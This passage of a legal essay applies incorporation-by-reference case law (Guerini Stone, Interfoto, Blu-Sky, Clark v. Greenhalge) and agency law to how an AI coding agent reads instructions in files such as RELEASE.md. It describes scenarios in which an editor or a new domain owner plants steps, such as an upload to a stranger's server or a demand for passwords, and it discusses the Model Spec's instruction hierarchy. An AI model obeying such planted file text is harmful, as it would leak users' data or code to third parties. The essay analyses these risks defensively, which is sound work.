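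The payment company might also add a line that widens the guide's own authority, such as one saying that AI agents may change any account setting without asking. The company can reasonably decide which of its guides applies to the shop's product, as the AAA does when it substitutes its consumer rules, but it can't decide how much control the owner has given the agent. *Blanton* is a poor model here, because Thapar relied on a long line of decisions that a lawyer could have explained to Piersing, and the shop owner has nothing comparable. The agent should apply the *First Options* standard more strictly than Thapar did. It should accept the wider permission only if the owner clearly gave it, and a link to a guide isn't enough.

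The federal approach suits instructions that affect many people. If a large company tells all its agents to follow a vendor's security guide, changes to the guide will affect staff and customers who didn't choose them. The company would do better to name an edition and have someone review each new one before the agents use it.

If the guide has vanished, the agent has to work out whether the owner cared about that particular guide or only about getting the connection working. The courts in *Khan* and *Ranzy* had to guess, but the agent can ask the owner. If the payment company has moved the guide elsewhere on its official website, the agent can use it there and mention the new address. It shouldn't switch to someone else's tutorial without telling the owner. An archived copy may help the agent understand the job, but it is not the "current" guide the owner asked for.

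A page that still loads can be more dangerous than one that has disappeared. If the payment company closes and lets its web address expire, a stranger can buy the address and publish a new "current setup guide" there. The owner's instruction would still lead to a page that looked right, but someone the owner never chose to trust would control it. An agent that finds signs that the web address has a new owner should stop before entering any passwords or payment details.

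## How much of a document comes in: Guerini Stone and Interfoto

A contract can clearly adopt a document, in a version that nobody disputes, without adopting every sentence in it. If the parties mentioned the document for one purpose, courts usually apply it only for that purpose. Courts may also leave out an onerous term, one so harsh or unusual that a general reference to the document may not be enough to make it binding. An instruction like "follow RELEASE.md" raises both problems, because the file may contain a line that has nothing to do with releases, or a line about releases that would shock the user.

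### A post office in San Juan

In December 1910 the P. J. Carlin Construction Company won a contract from the US government to build a post office and courthouse in San Juan, Puerto Rico. A few days later it hired a subcontractor, whose business became the Guerini Stone Company, to build the concrete walls, floors and roof for $64,750. Guerini had to do the work "agreeable to the drawings and specifications" of the government's architect. Carlin was to lay the foundations.

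In January 1911 Carlin told Guerini to start at once. Guerini's people arrived in February, but the foundations weren't ready until October. The foundations then sank, and in March 1912 the government stopped all work on the building. Guerini waited until May, then ended the contract and sued Carlin for $45,797.45.

Carlin's own contract let the government suspend the work whenever its architect thought this necessary, without paying for any resulting delay. The "General Conditions" at the front of the specifications also gave the government a right to suspend. The trial judge held that these terms bound Guerini too, so Carlin owed nothing for delays the government caused. The jury awarded Guerini only $6,609.25, including $3,000 for its tools.

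The US Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Guerini Stone Co. v. P. J. Carlin Construction Co.* (1916). Justice Pitney held that when parties refer to an outside document "for a particular purpose", it becomes part of their agreement for that purpose only. Carlin and Guerini had mentioned the drawings and specifications to show what Guerini had to build and how, not to decide who would bear the cost if the government stopped the job.

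Pitney hardly needed this rule for the suspension clause in the main contract, because the subcontract never referred to that contract. The rule matters more for the General Conditions, because they came with the specifications, which the subcontract did mention. Without it, Carlin could have argued that Guerini had accepted everything bundled with the drawings.

The suspension terms also conflicted with a promise in the subcontract. Carlin had agreed to supply everything that Guerini wasn't supplying without delaying Guerini, and to compensate Guerini for any loss if it failed. Pitney thought this promise covered the foundations, whoever was at fault for the delay. Carlin knew that the government could stop the work, so it could have written an exception into its promise, presumably by paying Guerini a higher price. A subcontractor can know what is in someone else's contract without agreeing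 to it, and since Carlin had written no exception, Pitney thought it didn't matter whether Guerini knew about the government's right.

### Plans that count only as plans

Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, gives several examples of the same rule. In one, a city engineer had inserted two provisions into a set of building plans. One banned assignment of the contract (transferring it to somebody else), and the other deducted money for delay. A contract that referred to the plans adopted them "only as plans", so neither provision became a term.

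This example is closer to an instruction file than *Guerini* is, because someone with access to a document used it to impose a rule on a different subject. A builder reads plans to find out where the walls go, and has no reason to search them for limits on transferring the contract.

According to Page, a subcontract's general reference to the main contract does not bind the subcontractor to a clause that makes the engineer's decisions final, or to one that bars payment for extra work done without a written order. In *Cuthbert v. Rickey*, a dispute over cut stone, the court likewise read a reference to the architect's specifications as covering only the shapes that the supplier had to cut.

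Much depends on how broadly a court describes the purpose. A deduction for delay relates to how a builder carries out the work, so a court that described the purpose as "how to do the job" might have incorporated it. Pitney kept the description narrow by considering what the parties needed the drawings and specifications for.

A court may also find that a document is unsuited to supplying contract terms. In *Alexander v Standard Telephones & Cables (No 2)* (1991), an English case, a company made two older employees redundant, having chosen whom to dismiss based on the skills it needed. Its collective agreement with the unions provided for selection by length of service, and the two argued that this rule was part of their own employment contracts.

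There was no evidence that their contracts expressly adopted the agreement, so Justice Hobhouse considered whether they did so by implication and decided that they did not. The agreement described itself as a "procedure" agreement and dealt mainly with relations between the company and the unions. Hobhouse accepted that a rule on length of service could give individual employees rights, but he thought the wording of this one too weak to do so when none of the surrounding provisions did. Clear words in the employment contracts could have changed the result.

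RELEASE.md might contain a similar sentence, such as "we aim to publish on the first Tuesday of the month". The maintainers probably wrote it to coordinate with each other. A user who writes "follow RELEASE.md" on a Friday is probably not ordering the agent to wait until that Tuesday, though the agent could mention the usual date.

### Documents that lead to other documents

Chains of reference like the one in *Thompson*, from ticket to timetable, also occur between businesses. Habas, for example, bought steel scrap from Sometal under 15 successive contracts. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Habas Sinai Ve Tibbi Gazlar Isthisal Endustri AS v Sometal SAL* describes the last, from June 2008, as a typed sheet that covered matters such as quantity, price and shipment. For everything else, it referred to "our previous contracts". Some of those contracts were just as brief and referred to earlier ones in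 the same way. A reader had to go back to the longer contracts Sometal had drafted to find a clause requiring arbitration in London.

Habas argued that such general words could not bring in an arbitration clause. English courts usually require a specific mention before they take an arbitration clause from one contract into another. But according to Mondaq's *Habas Sinai Ve Tibbi Gazlar isthisal Endustri AS v Sometal SAL*, Justice Christopher Clarke held in 2010 that there was no good reason for this stricter approach when the earlier contracts were between the same parties. Habas and Sometal had already agreed with each other to arbitrate in London. A businessman who agreed to "all" the previous terms would be surprised to learn that the arbitration clause was excluded.

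Clarke also had to choose among the earlier contracts, because the first three, which Habas had drafted, provided for arbitration in Turkey. He chose the later ones because the last of Habas's contracts was almost three years old and Sometal or its agent had done the drafting since.

Shipping provides the best argument for being stricter about incorporating terms from other people's contracts. A cargo buyer may receive a bill of lading that adopts the terms of the charterparty, the contract for hiring the ship, without ever seeing those terms. The High Court's *Stellar Shipping Co LLC v Hudson Shipping Lines* quotes this among the reasons for caution that Clarke had collected from earlier cases. An arbitration clause also has little to do with carrying the cargo, and one written for disputes between a shipowner and a charterer may not fit a dispute with a cargo buyer.

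Clarke admitted that the exact basis for the stricter rule was "debatable". In *Stellar*, Justice Hamblen no longer gave weight to one of the traditional reasons, that arbitration takes away access to the courts. The concern about unseen terms is a stronger reason, and it applies to any term that two businesses wrote for themselves and then try to apply to someone else.

*Barrier v Redhall* (2016) involved both kinds of reference. Redhall had a contract with BAE for work on submarines and hired Barrier to paint them. Fenwick Elliott's *The incorporation of arbitration agreements* explains that the subcontract adopted Redhall's standard terms, which should have been on the back of the purchase order but were missing. Judge Behrens held that the arbitration clause in those terms still bound Barrier, which could have asked for a copy.

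Redhall also argued that the subcontract adopted the arbitration clause in Redhall's contract with BAE. Behrens rejected this because the subcontract did not clearly adopt the clause, which would have needed rewriting to make sense in a painting subcontract. Barrier could therefore be bound by Redhall's own terms without having seen them, but not by a clause Redhall had agreed with BAE.

A chain of documents also makes it harder to prove what anyone agreed to. Wolters Kluwer's *Clear Consent at Sea* proposes that courts dealing with changing online terms ask whether the terms were reasonably available and whether the parties can show which version applied. Both questions have to be answered again for each extra document in the chain.

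### The bill for 47 photographs

A term can serve the right purpose and still surprise the other party. Stiletto, an advertising agency, telephoned Interfoto, a photographic library it had not used before. Interfoto sent 47 transparencies with a delivery note that had nine printed conditions. One required Stiletto to return the transparencies within 14 days or pay £5 a day, plus tax, for each one. Nobody at Stiletto read the conditions. The agency returned the transparencies after four weeks, and Interfoto billed it £3,783.50.

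The seemingly modest daily charge of £5 per transparency adds up to £3,290 for 47 transparencies over 14 extra days. Value added tax at 15% accounts for the rest.

In *Interfoto Picture Library Ltd v Stiletto Visual Programmes Ltd*, decided in November 1987 and reported in 1989, the Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge's order that Stiletto pay. According to WordDisk's page on the case, Lord Justice Dillon required special notice of any "particularly onerous or unusual" term. Lord Justice Bingham considered whether it was fair to hold Stiletto to the condition. In his view, failing to read the note did not excuse Stiletto, but the company escaped the fee because Interfoto had not done what was necessary to draw attention to the condition.

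Stiletto still had to pay a reasonable amount for keeping the transparencies. The court allowed £3.50 per transparency per week, a tenth of the rate in the condition. For the two extra weeks, that comes to £329.

Lord Denning made a similar point in 1956, when he wrote that some clauses would need red ink and a red hand pointing to them. American law has a comparable limit on standard forms. Page describes a borrower who agreed to give a mortgage "in your usual form" but did not have to accept unusual terms, such as a demand for payment in gold.

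A large fee can still bind a customer who has good reason to expect it. In 2008 the High Court considered claims by eight suppliers over transparencies that went missing after being supplied to a group of magazine publishers. Maitland Chambers' *Photolibrary Group Ltd & Ors v Burda Senator Verlag GMBH* reports that the delivery notes' fees for lost transparencies were binding. The fees were plainly stated, normal for the business and known to the publishers.

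### Terms behind a link

Blu-Sky Solutions, a mobile phone supplier, telephoned Be Caring, a social care provider, and offered it cheaper service for 800 phones. Be Caring's chief executive signed an order form for a contract lasting at least four years, at £9,600 a month. Birketts' *Am I bound by the small print in a contract* quotes the form's wording, that all orders are "subject to and incorporate our standard terms". This is much clearer than "subject to" alone, which failed in *Affinity*. By signing, she acknowledged on Be Caring's behalf that it had read the terms on Blu-Sky's website, although it had not.

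Be Caring cancelled before Blu-Sky connected any phones. Under clause 4.6 of the terms, Blu-Sky claimed an "administration charge" of £225 for each phone, or £180,000 plus tax in total. The rental worked out at £12 per phone per month, so the charge equalled almost 19 months' rental.

Judge Stephen Davies rejected the claim in the High Court case *Blu-Sky Solutions Ltd v Be Caring Ltd* (2021). He held that the contract incorporated the standard terms but not the cancellation charge, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court considers whether onerous term in standard terms incorporated by reference* (2021) explains. He described the clause as "cunningly concealed in the middle of a dense thicket". According to Mayer Brown's *Legal developments in construction law* (2021), the clause was in a section with an innocuous title, and Blu-Sky could and should have sent the terms with the order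 form under a prominent heading.

Davies also held that the charge was a penalty, which would have made it void even if it had been part of the contract. Lewis Silkin's *Onerous term not incorporated into a contract and was a penalty anyway* (2021) reports that he gave little weight to other dealers' use of similar clauses. In the magazine case, the normal level of the fees helped the suppliers, but the publishers there knew about those fees. Nobody at Be Caring, a buyer from outside the trade, had read the cancellation clause, so common practice among dealers was poor evidence of what it expected.

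In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), the Court of Appeal became the first English appellate court to consider how online contracts incorporate standard terms. In August 2015 Joan Parker-Grennan paid £5 to play an instant-win game on the National Lottery website, which Camelot ran. Two matching 15s flashed on her screen, with a message that she had won £10. But a fault in the animation software also produced a pair of 1s, which did not flash and corresponded to a £1 million prize. She took a screenshot and claimed the £1 million.

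Camelot relied on rules that allowed only one prize per play and made its computer's list of winners decisive. Players had to look in several places to find these rules. A menu below the "Play" button opened the procedures for that game, which linked to the rules for all instant-win games and to the terms for online accounts. Before playing, Parker-Grennan had clicked "I Accept" on a page that summarised recent changes and linked to the full text.

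Lady Justice Andrews held that Camelot had done enough to incorporate its terms. Players expect a game to have rules, and a limit of one prize per play was not unusual, so Camelot did not have to highlight it. Parker-Grennan's lawyer argued that a website should make customers scroll through the terms before accepting them. Andrews thought customers would either give up or scroll to the end without reading. A business has to give customers a sufficient opportunity to read the terms, and a link can be enough.

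However, Andrews thought that clicking "I Accept" might not bind customers who had too little time to read the terms, or who had to open so many links that the terms were not "readily or easily accessible". One rule let Camelot cancel a win if the screen did not match the computer's result. She thought Camelot might not have been able to rely on it if the screen had flashed up a £1 million win and then confirmed it. These remarks were not essential to the decision, because Andrews thought Parker-Grennan had won only £10 even under the terms that she accepted were binding.

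The test for onerous terms is vague. Andrews quoted an earlier judge, Lady Justice Hale, who wrote that the words "onerous or unusual" are "not terms of art" and that some terms need more notice than others, depending on their effect. Sharrock-Mason, in *Court of Appeal Considers Incorporation of Terms Into Online Contracts*, criticizes the judgment for leaving online traders "without much legal guidance". Hausfeld's *Time for consumer law reform in relation to online contracts* focuses more on consumers, who could suffer injustice under rules that judges developed before the internet. Andrews declined to lay down general principles because the court lacked the evidence. She suggested that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, might review the subject again.

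The criticism is fair, but a precise list of onerous terms would be easy to evade. If judges required special notice of every fee above £100, a supplier could charge ten separate fees of £90. A vague test also causes less trouble for an AI agent than for a business, because the agent can ask the user about a doubtful line before acting on it.

### Four lines in RELEASE.md

Suppose RELEASE.md contains four lines that the user has never read. One requires every entry in the list of changes to begin with a verb. Another instructs the agent to buy a month's access to a faster build service. A third instructs it to attach the original bug reports to the public release notes, and those reports contain customers' names and email addresses. The last is "then follow PUBLISHING.md".

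"Follow RELEASE.md" covers the formatting line. The user referred to the file to explain how to prepare the release, and wording the change list is part of that. Following the line has no downside and nobody would be upset to discover it later, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it or even mention it.

A different formatting line could fall outside the instruction. If RELEASE.md told the agent to reformat every source file in the project, or to use a certain style in all its future work for the user, the line would resemble the engineer's ban on assignment. It would be a rule about something else in a file about releases. The agent should ignore such a line unless the release depends on it.

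The spending line is probably not covered, although it serves the purpose of the release. A user who asks for a release expects the agent to use the project's existing tools, not to take out a new subscription. The agent should state the price and ask before buying anything. It shouldn't treat the fact that many other projects pay for the same service as evidence that the user agrees, since Davies was not impressed by a similar argument about mobile phone dealers.

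The agent can, however, run a build without asking if the project already pays a small amount for each one and the user knows this, because the cost is like the fees that the magazine publishers knew about. It should still work out the total first. A $2 test costs $800 if the guide requires it on 400 combinations of devices and software, and Stiletto's £5 a day grew in the same way.

If the user doesn't reply, the agent can use the project's existing, slower build service. This is a little like the reasonable payment in *Interfoto*, where Stiletto had to pay for what it had used, but not at the surprising rate. The agent has more reason to be careful than the Court of Appeal did, because the court could reduce a bill that Stiletto had not yet paid, while the user may be unable to recover money the agent has already spent.

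"Follow RELEASE.md" does not cover the line about bug reports, even though the line arguably meets the purpose limit. Release notes are part of a release, and the bug reports explain what the new version fixes. But publishing customers' email addresses is a very surprising release step, and nobody can make them private again. The agent should publish the notes without the reports and tell the user why. If it can reliably remove the names and addresses, it could offer to attach the edited reports.

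The warning has to come from the agent, because a user who never opens RELEASE.md won't see the line even if the editor puts it in capitals at the top. Blu-Sky, by contrast, could have warned Be Caring with a prominent heading, because Be Caring was going to receive the document.

If the user had read the line last week and then wrote "follow RELEASE.md", they would find it harder to claim surprise. The agent should still check that the user remembers what is in the reports, because the customers have not agreed to anything. Knowing about a line also doesn't bring it in if it has the wrong purpose, just as it didn't matter whether Guerini knew about the government's right to suspend the work. A user may have read a paragraph in RELEASE.md about answering journalists' questions without having asked the agent to answer any.

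Whether the instruction covers PUBLISHING.md depends mainly on whose document it is. If it is in the same repository and the user has used it for earlier releases, the agent can follow it for ordinary steps, much as Clarke followed the references back through Habas's dealings with Sometal. The agent should ask sooner if the user is new to the project.

A link to another organisation's release guide is more like a reference to someone else's contract. That organisation wrote the guide for its own servers, passwords and approval rules. If the agent would have to replace half of those details to make the guide work, the user probably did not mean to adopt it, just as BAE's arbitration clause did not suit Barrier's painting job. The agent can read the guide for information, but it should ask before treating its steps as the user's instructions.

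PUBLISHING.md also applies only for the purpose of the release. If it explains how to send the project's monthly newsletter, the agent still has no instruction to send one. The limit on surprises applies to PUBLISHING.md too. Otherwise, an editor could get the bug reports published just by moving the line about them there from RELEASE.md.

Long chains of files are a problem even though an agent can open them all in seconds. Andrews was concerned that too many links might make it hard for customers to find the terms, and a user who wants to know what they have authorised has the same difficulty. When PUBLISHING.md leads to a third file and that leads to a fourth, the agent should list the files it intends to follow. Camelot dealt with conflicts by giving the procedures for the particular game priority over its general rules. If two files conflict and there is no such written order of priority,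 the agent should prefer RELEASE.md, because it is the only file the user named.

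## Instructions that are not bargains: a will that pointed to a notebook

Every contract discussed so far was an exchange. Shaw gave the University of California his patents in return for royalties, and Barrier painted submarines for money. The main objection to using contract law as a model for instruction files is that courts developed their rules on incorporated documents to decide what people had bargained for, and a user who tells an agent to "follow RELEASE.md" has made no bargain. The agent promises nothing in return, and the user can withdraw the instruction a minute later.

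The objection weakens some of those rules, including the default in *Shaw* that favoured Monday's text. But a rule about identifying the right document, or the right version, may not depend on an exchange. The law of wills is a good test of this, because wills often refer to other documents and the writer of a will gets nothing in return for it. The writer can also revoke the will at any time before death, and leaves an executor to carry out the instructions.

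### The painting over the fireplace

Helen Nesmith signed a will in 1977 that named her cousin, Frederic Greenhalge, as executor and left him her physical belongings. Article Fifth made an exception for anything she gave to other people "by a memorandum left by me and known to him", or in accordance with her "known wishes". In 1972, she and Greenhalge had drawn up a list of 49 gifts headed "MEMORANDUM", which she revised in 1976. Neither version included a large oil painting of a farm, dated 1833.

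Nesmith also kept a plastic-covered notebook in a desk drawer, titled "List to be given Helen Nesmith 1979". One entry read "Ginny Clark farm picture hanging over fireplace. Ma's room." Virginia Clark was an old friend and former neighbour who had often admired the painting. Early in 1980 Nesmith told Clark that the painting would be hers one day, and said she would record the gift in a book. She also told two of her nurses about the gift, and had a third nurse print it in the notebook below her own handwriting so that Greenhalge would know.

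Nesmith died in January 1986. Greenhalge followed some of the entries in the notebook and took everything it gave him, but he kept the painting because he wanted it. The painting was worth $1,800, in an estate of more than $2,000,000. Clark sued and won in three courts, the last being the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Clark v. Greenhalge* (1991).

Greenhalge admitted that Nesmith had wanted Clark to have the painting, so his arguments were mostly about the document. Nobody had labelled the notebook a memorandum. Article Fifth mentioned "a" memorandum, which he took to mean the 1972 list alone. He also claimed he had not known about the notebook until after Nesmith's death.

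Justice Nolan rejected all of this. The notebook served the purpose of a memorandum, whatever its title, and nothing in Article Fifth limited Nesmith to one. A nurse had testified that Greenhalge knew about the notebook and what was in it. Nolan also criticised him for distributing Nesmith's belongings selectively. An AI agent could make a similar mistake by treating the convenient steps in a file as binding and the rest as mere information.

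### Why the notebook had to exist first

A more serious problem was that the notebook was dated two years after the will. People must sign a will in front of witnesses, and nobody had witnessed the notebook. Under *Newton v. Seaman's Friend Soc'y*, an 1881 decision of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, a will can incorporate an unwitnessed paper only if the paper already exists when the writer signs the will and there is clear proof that it is the paper the will refers to.

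The usual justification for this rule is the risk of fraud. If a will could adopt papers that didn't exist yet, anyone with access to the writer's desk could slip in a page later. The page would matter only after the writer had died and could no longer say whether it was genuine.

Two codicils, which are signed and witnessed amendments to a will, saved Clark's gift. Nesmith signed them in May and October 1980, and each confirmed the parts of the will that it didn't change, including Article Fifth. The courts treated her as having adopted Article Fifth again on those dates, when the notebook already existed.

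Nolan was less careful about the timing than the rule requires. He wrote that Nesmith meant to keep the right to change these gifts without formally amending her will. That would make the reference a moving one, and the existing-document rule allows only fixed references. If Nesmith had added the painting in 1982, her wishes would have been just as clear, but the entry should have failed because she signed no codicil after it.

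He also relied on a finding that the notebook existed when Nesmith signed the codicils, but he did not date the entry about the painting. She could have added that entry to an existing notebook after signing. Her conversation with Clark suggests that she wrote it early in 1980, before she signed either codicil. RELEASE.md has the same problem because the file existed on Monday but did not contain the upload step.

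Massachusetts later put the rule into legislation. *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 190B § 2-510* (2008), in force since 2011, lets a will incorporate a writing that exists when the will is signed, if the will shows this intention and describes the writing well enough to identify it. A reference to legislation can also be fixed to a date. Another Massachusetts section, headed *Incorporation by Reference*, lets people dispose of their estates under a particular chapter of the state's laws, and applies the chapter as it stood on the day they signed.

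The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that American states can adopt, has the same general rule but makes an exception for lists of personal belongings. Section 2-513 lets a will refer to a separate list that the writer makes or changes after signing the will. The list can't give away money. It needs no witnesses, but the writer must sign it and describe the items and recipients with reasonable certainty. Nesmith's notebook might not have qualified even under this exception, because Nolan didn't mention a signature.

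The exception allows some risk of fraud so that people don't need a new codicil every time they promise someone a teapot. That tradeoff is reasonable for most household belongings, but the model law sets no limit on value, so it would also cover a diamond necklace. Only the person who made the will can change the list, so neither Greenhalge nor a helpful nurse could add gifts of their own.

These rules weaken the objection about bargains. Nesmith had no contract with Greenhalge or Clark, yet the courts still had to decide whether she had adopted the notebook, whether her description covered it and whether it existed early enough. The traditional timing rule for wills is stricter than the default in *Shaw*, because a contract can expressly adopt later changes and a will generally can't.

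### What an agent may reasonably believe

An instruction to prepare a release is more like an order to an assistant than a contract or a will. Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, and the American Law Institute summarised it in the Restatement (Third) of Agency in 2006. Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct call for or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act.

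The relevant time for RELEASE.md would therefore be Wednesday, when the agent does the work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites a comment in the Restatement that even detailed, clear instructions leave the agent to decide what to do at the time of acting. An agent who learns something on Tuesday has to take it into account on Wednesday.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example of how much an order can imply. At three in the afternoon, a boss gives an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss says it is urgent and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, given the urgency and the lack of directions, so the boss would have to cover the cost.

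They also mention a hypothetical AI agent that is asked for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The ticket might help it get the ingredients, but no assistant could reasonably believe the user wanted a ticket.

The new test command in RELEASE.md is like the courier, since the agent needs some way to run the tests. The upload is harder to justify, particularly if the last ten releases didn't include one. An editor wrote the new line, so it isn't the user's own words or conduct. It is evidence of how the project now does releases, and the agent can weigh it by who wrote it and why.

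Agency law also includes a duty of loyalty, which incorporation by reference lacks. Kolt quotes DeMott's *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014) on this duty, under which an agent may not exploit a gap or ambiguity in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. Suppose the second server belongs to a company that collects other people's software. Read literally, "follow RELEASE.md" could arguably cover the upload, but a loyal agent would not choose that reading without asking.

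### Whether agency law suits software

AI agents are probably not agents in the legal sense. The Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither agents nor principals. Kolt notes that the words "at present" qualify this comment and that scholars have argued both sides. He leaves the question open and uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for finding problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has too much discretion.

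He has less confidence in the usual remedies. A principal can offer a human agent a share of the profits, check the work, or sue. An AI agent may not respond to money or penalties, and its actions may be too fast or too hard to interpret for anyone to monitor.

Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to treat software as a human agent. Legal agency depends on consent from both sides, and software can't consent. They would use agency law as a list of "harms to avoid and goals to meet", and have engineers work out how to meet it. For example, a shop's software interface can refuse an order that an AI agent has no permission to place. A project could similarly protect itself from the upload by not giving the agent a password for any server but its own.

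The lack of consent matters more for deciding who is liable for a mistake than for reading an instruction. The user wants the same release whether a colleague or a program prepares it, so the question in section 2.02 is still the right one, but it depends heavily on the word "reasonably". A human assistant learns what is reasonable from years of dealing with other people, and an AI agent may not have comparable judgement.

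Contracts provide some evidence on this. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts. They gave readers the rest, described an event that would make the hidden term matter, and asked them to predict the term. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers got 59% right and language models 88%.

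The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that roughly two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and the rest from the contract's wording.

If these results carry over to release guides, an agent should be good at guessing that a user wants the tests run, because most users do. It would be worse at guessing that a user, unlike most, never lets the package leave the company's own servers. A 40% error rate would be far too high for an upload that nobody can undo. The experiment also measured only predictions, and even a correct guess that the user would agree doesn't give the agent authority unless the user's own words or conduct support it.

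It can also be unclear whose intention the agent should look for. Arbel and Hoffman cite James Toomey's argument that AI agents can't intend to make contracts, any more than a cloud that happens to spell out words intends to send a message. If he is right, a contract negotiated by two programs needs a human intention from somewhere else. "Follow RELEASE.md" avoids this problem when a person writes it, because the agent looks for that person's intention, not its own.

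The same problem arises if one AI agent passes the instruction to another. As Kolt explains, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the agent reasonably believes the principal consents. An AI agent that receives an order from another should likewise try to trace it to a person, because if the first agent invented the order, the second has nobody's assent to interpret.

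### Whose understanding counts, and who pays for mistakes

Contract, wills and agency law all start with the words or conduct of the person whose authority is at stake. A stranger can't give a document force by writing it and leaving it where the executor or agent will find it. None of the three requires a perfect description of the document. Nolan accepted a notebook as a "memorandum" for much the same reason that Justice Tufte overlooked the wrong title on BNI's terms.

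Contract, will and agency law differ on whose understanding counts. In *Shaw*, Justice Scotland considered only the objective meaning of the University's form. Justice Nolan could consider what Nesmith had told her friend and her nurses because he was trying to find out what she herself wanted. Greenhalge had given nothing in return for the painting, which made it less unfair to hold him to evidence outside the will. Under agency law, the agent's reasonable understanding of the principal counts.

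An AI agent should be as open to evidence as Nolan was and consider anything the user has told it about releases, but it can't know about a remark the user made to a colleague at lunch. Agency law is more realistic because it judges an agent by what the agent could reasonably have understood.

The drawback of this approach is that a principal who leaves a decision to an agent is bound by the result if the agent acted reasonably, as Desai and Riedl point out, even if the principal regrets it. The boss has to pay the $150. A user whose agent makes a reasonable but wrong guess about the upload may have no way to get the package back, so the agent should ask even when it thinks its guess is probably right.

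### When the user is the only editor

Suppose only the user can edit RELEASE.md, and the user added the upload on Tuesday. Contract law gives the agent no reason to hesitate. Douglas and the Bank of America cardholders needed protection from changes written by someone else, but this user wrote the change and knows about it. Under agency law, the edit is the principal's own conduct and good evidence of what the principal now wants.

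Only the traditional rule for wills would exclude the new step, because the step didn't exist on Monday. The reason for that rule doesn't apply while the user is alive and can correct the agent. The exception for personal belongings is a better model, so the agent should follow the edited file.

The agent still needs some assurance that the user made the edit. The Uniform Probate Code requires a signature, but a change in a software project can carry the user's name when a program made it under the user's account. The new line should also read like a decision, because people write half-formed ideas in their own files, and "maybe try the second server?" is not an instruction to use it. Nesmith left much less doubt, since she told several people about the gift and had a nurse write it down again.

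### When the agent can ask

Suppose that a colleague added the upload, and the user is at their desk. Nolan had to reconstruct Nesmith's wishes five years after her death, but the agent can ask the user and get an answer in a minute. Agency law reflects this advantage better than the other two. An agent must sometimes seek clarification, and must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know. Kolt notes, however, that asking can undermine the value of delegating.

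The agent's question needs to be specific because a general confirmation can take in a whole document. Nesmith's codicils confirmed her will in general terms, and that was enough to bring in the notebook. If the agent asks only whether to use the new test command and the user replies "yes, carry on with the guide", a court following *Clark* might treat the reply as adopting the whole file, including the upload. The agent shouldn't read it that way, because Nesmith had written the notebook and knew what was in it, while this user may never have seen the line about the upload.

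### When nobody can reach the user

A release might start at two in the morning, while the user is asleep. This is the closest of the three situations to a will, and the risk of fraud is again a good reason for caution, because the best time for someone to edit the file and misuse the agent is when the agent can't ask the user. Apart from routine corrections, the agent should treat the version from the time of the instruction as the limit of what the user has approved, and skip the upload.

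The courts had to decide who got the painting after Nesmith had died, but the user will be back, and most releases can wait until morning. If the new upload has replaced the old way of publishing and the old way no longer works, the agent should build the package and leave it unpublished until the user returns.

Waiting can also do harm, for example when the release fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using. The emergency rule that Kolt describes for subagents applies when an agent can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. By analogy, if the user had already asked for the release, the agent could publish the fix overnight through the project's usual server. It could also halt a release after finding a password in the package, even if no version of RELEASE.md told it to check. Sending the package to an unfamiliar server would rarely protect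 the user, so the emergency would not justify it.

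## The published rules for AI assistants: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

Agency law judges an agent by what it could reasonably have understood, so a company that builds an AI agent has to decide what its model should take an instruction to mean. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how each company wants its models to treat instructions, including those inside files. Neither document binds a user the way a contract does, but both deal with text that reaches an AI agent while it works, so they apply more directly to an instruction like "follow RELEASE.md" than any of the court decisions do.

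### How the Model Spec sorts instructions

In the Model Spec of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) set out a step-by-step procedure. The assistant begins by collecting candidate instructions. These are the instructions in the Model Spec itself, together with any in the ordinary, unquoted text of messages from OpenAI, the developer of the product or the user. Each candidate then takes the authority level of its source:

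| Level | Source |
|---|---|
| Root | Sections of the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | Other rules from OpenAI, including its system messages |
| Developer | The developer's messages, and defaults set at this level |
| User | The user's messages, and defaults set at this level |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Quoted text, attachments, tool outputs and the assistant's own messages |

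The guideline level is for weak defaults. A user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

Next, the assistant removes any candidate instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, or that a later message at the same level replaces. It also removes any that looks like a mistake, such as one where someone seems to have left out a "not". The assistant follows the remaining instructions.

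Text at the bottom level counts as a candidate instruction only if an applicable instruction delegates authority to it. When a coding agent opens RELEASE.md, it receives the text as the output of a tool, which is a program the agent uses for tasks such as reading files. The steps in RELEASE.md therefore start with no authority, however firmly they are worded.

Suppose the developer of a coding tool has told the agent never to send files outside the company's servers. A user then writes "prepare the release following RELEASE.md", and the file includes an upload to a stranger's server. The user's instruction delegates authority to the file, so the agent can follow its steps to run the tests and raise the version number. But the agent has to skip the upload because it conflicts with the developer's instruction. An instruction can pass on only "some of" its authority, as OpenAI puts it, and the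 user had no authority to overrule the developer.

The ranking settles that case without anyone having to decide whether the user agreed to the upload. It helps less when only the user and the file disagree. If the user writes "follow RELEASE.md, but don't upload anything" and the agent then opens a file that requires an upload, the procedure doesn't determine which prevails. If the file had the user's full authority, its upload requirement would arguably be a later instruction at the same level and would cancel the user's own words, which no user could want. Delegated text should therefore rank just below the instruction that delegated authority to it, much as Judge Lazar in *Williams* let the clause the parties had added prevail over the printed form.

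### Files that the user never mentioned

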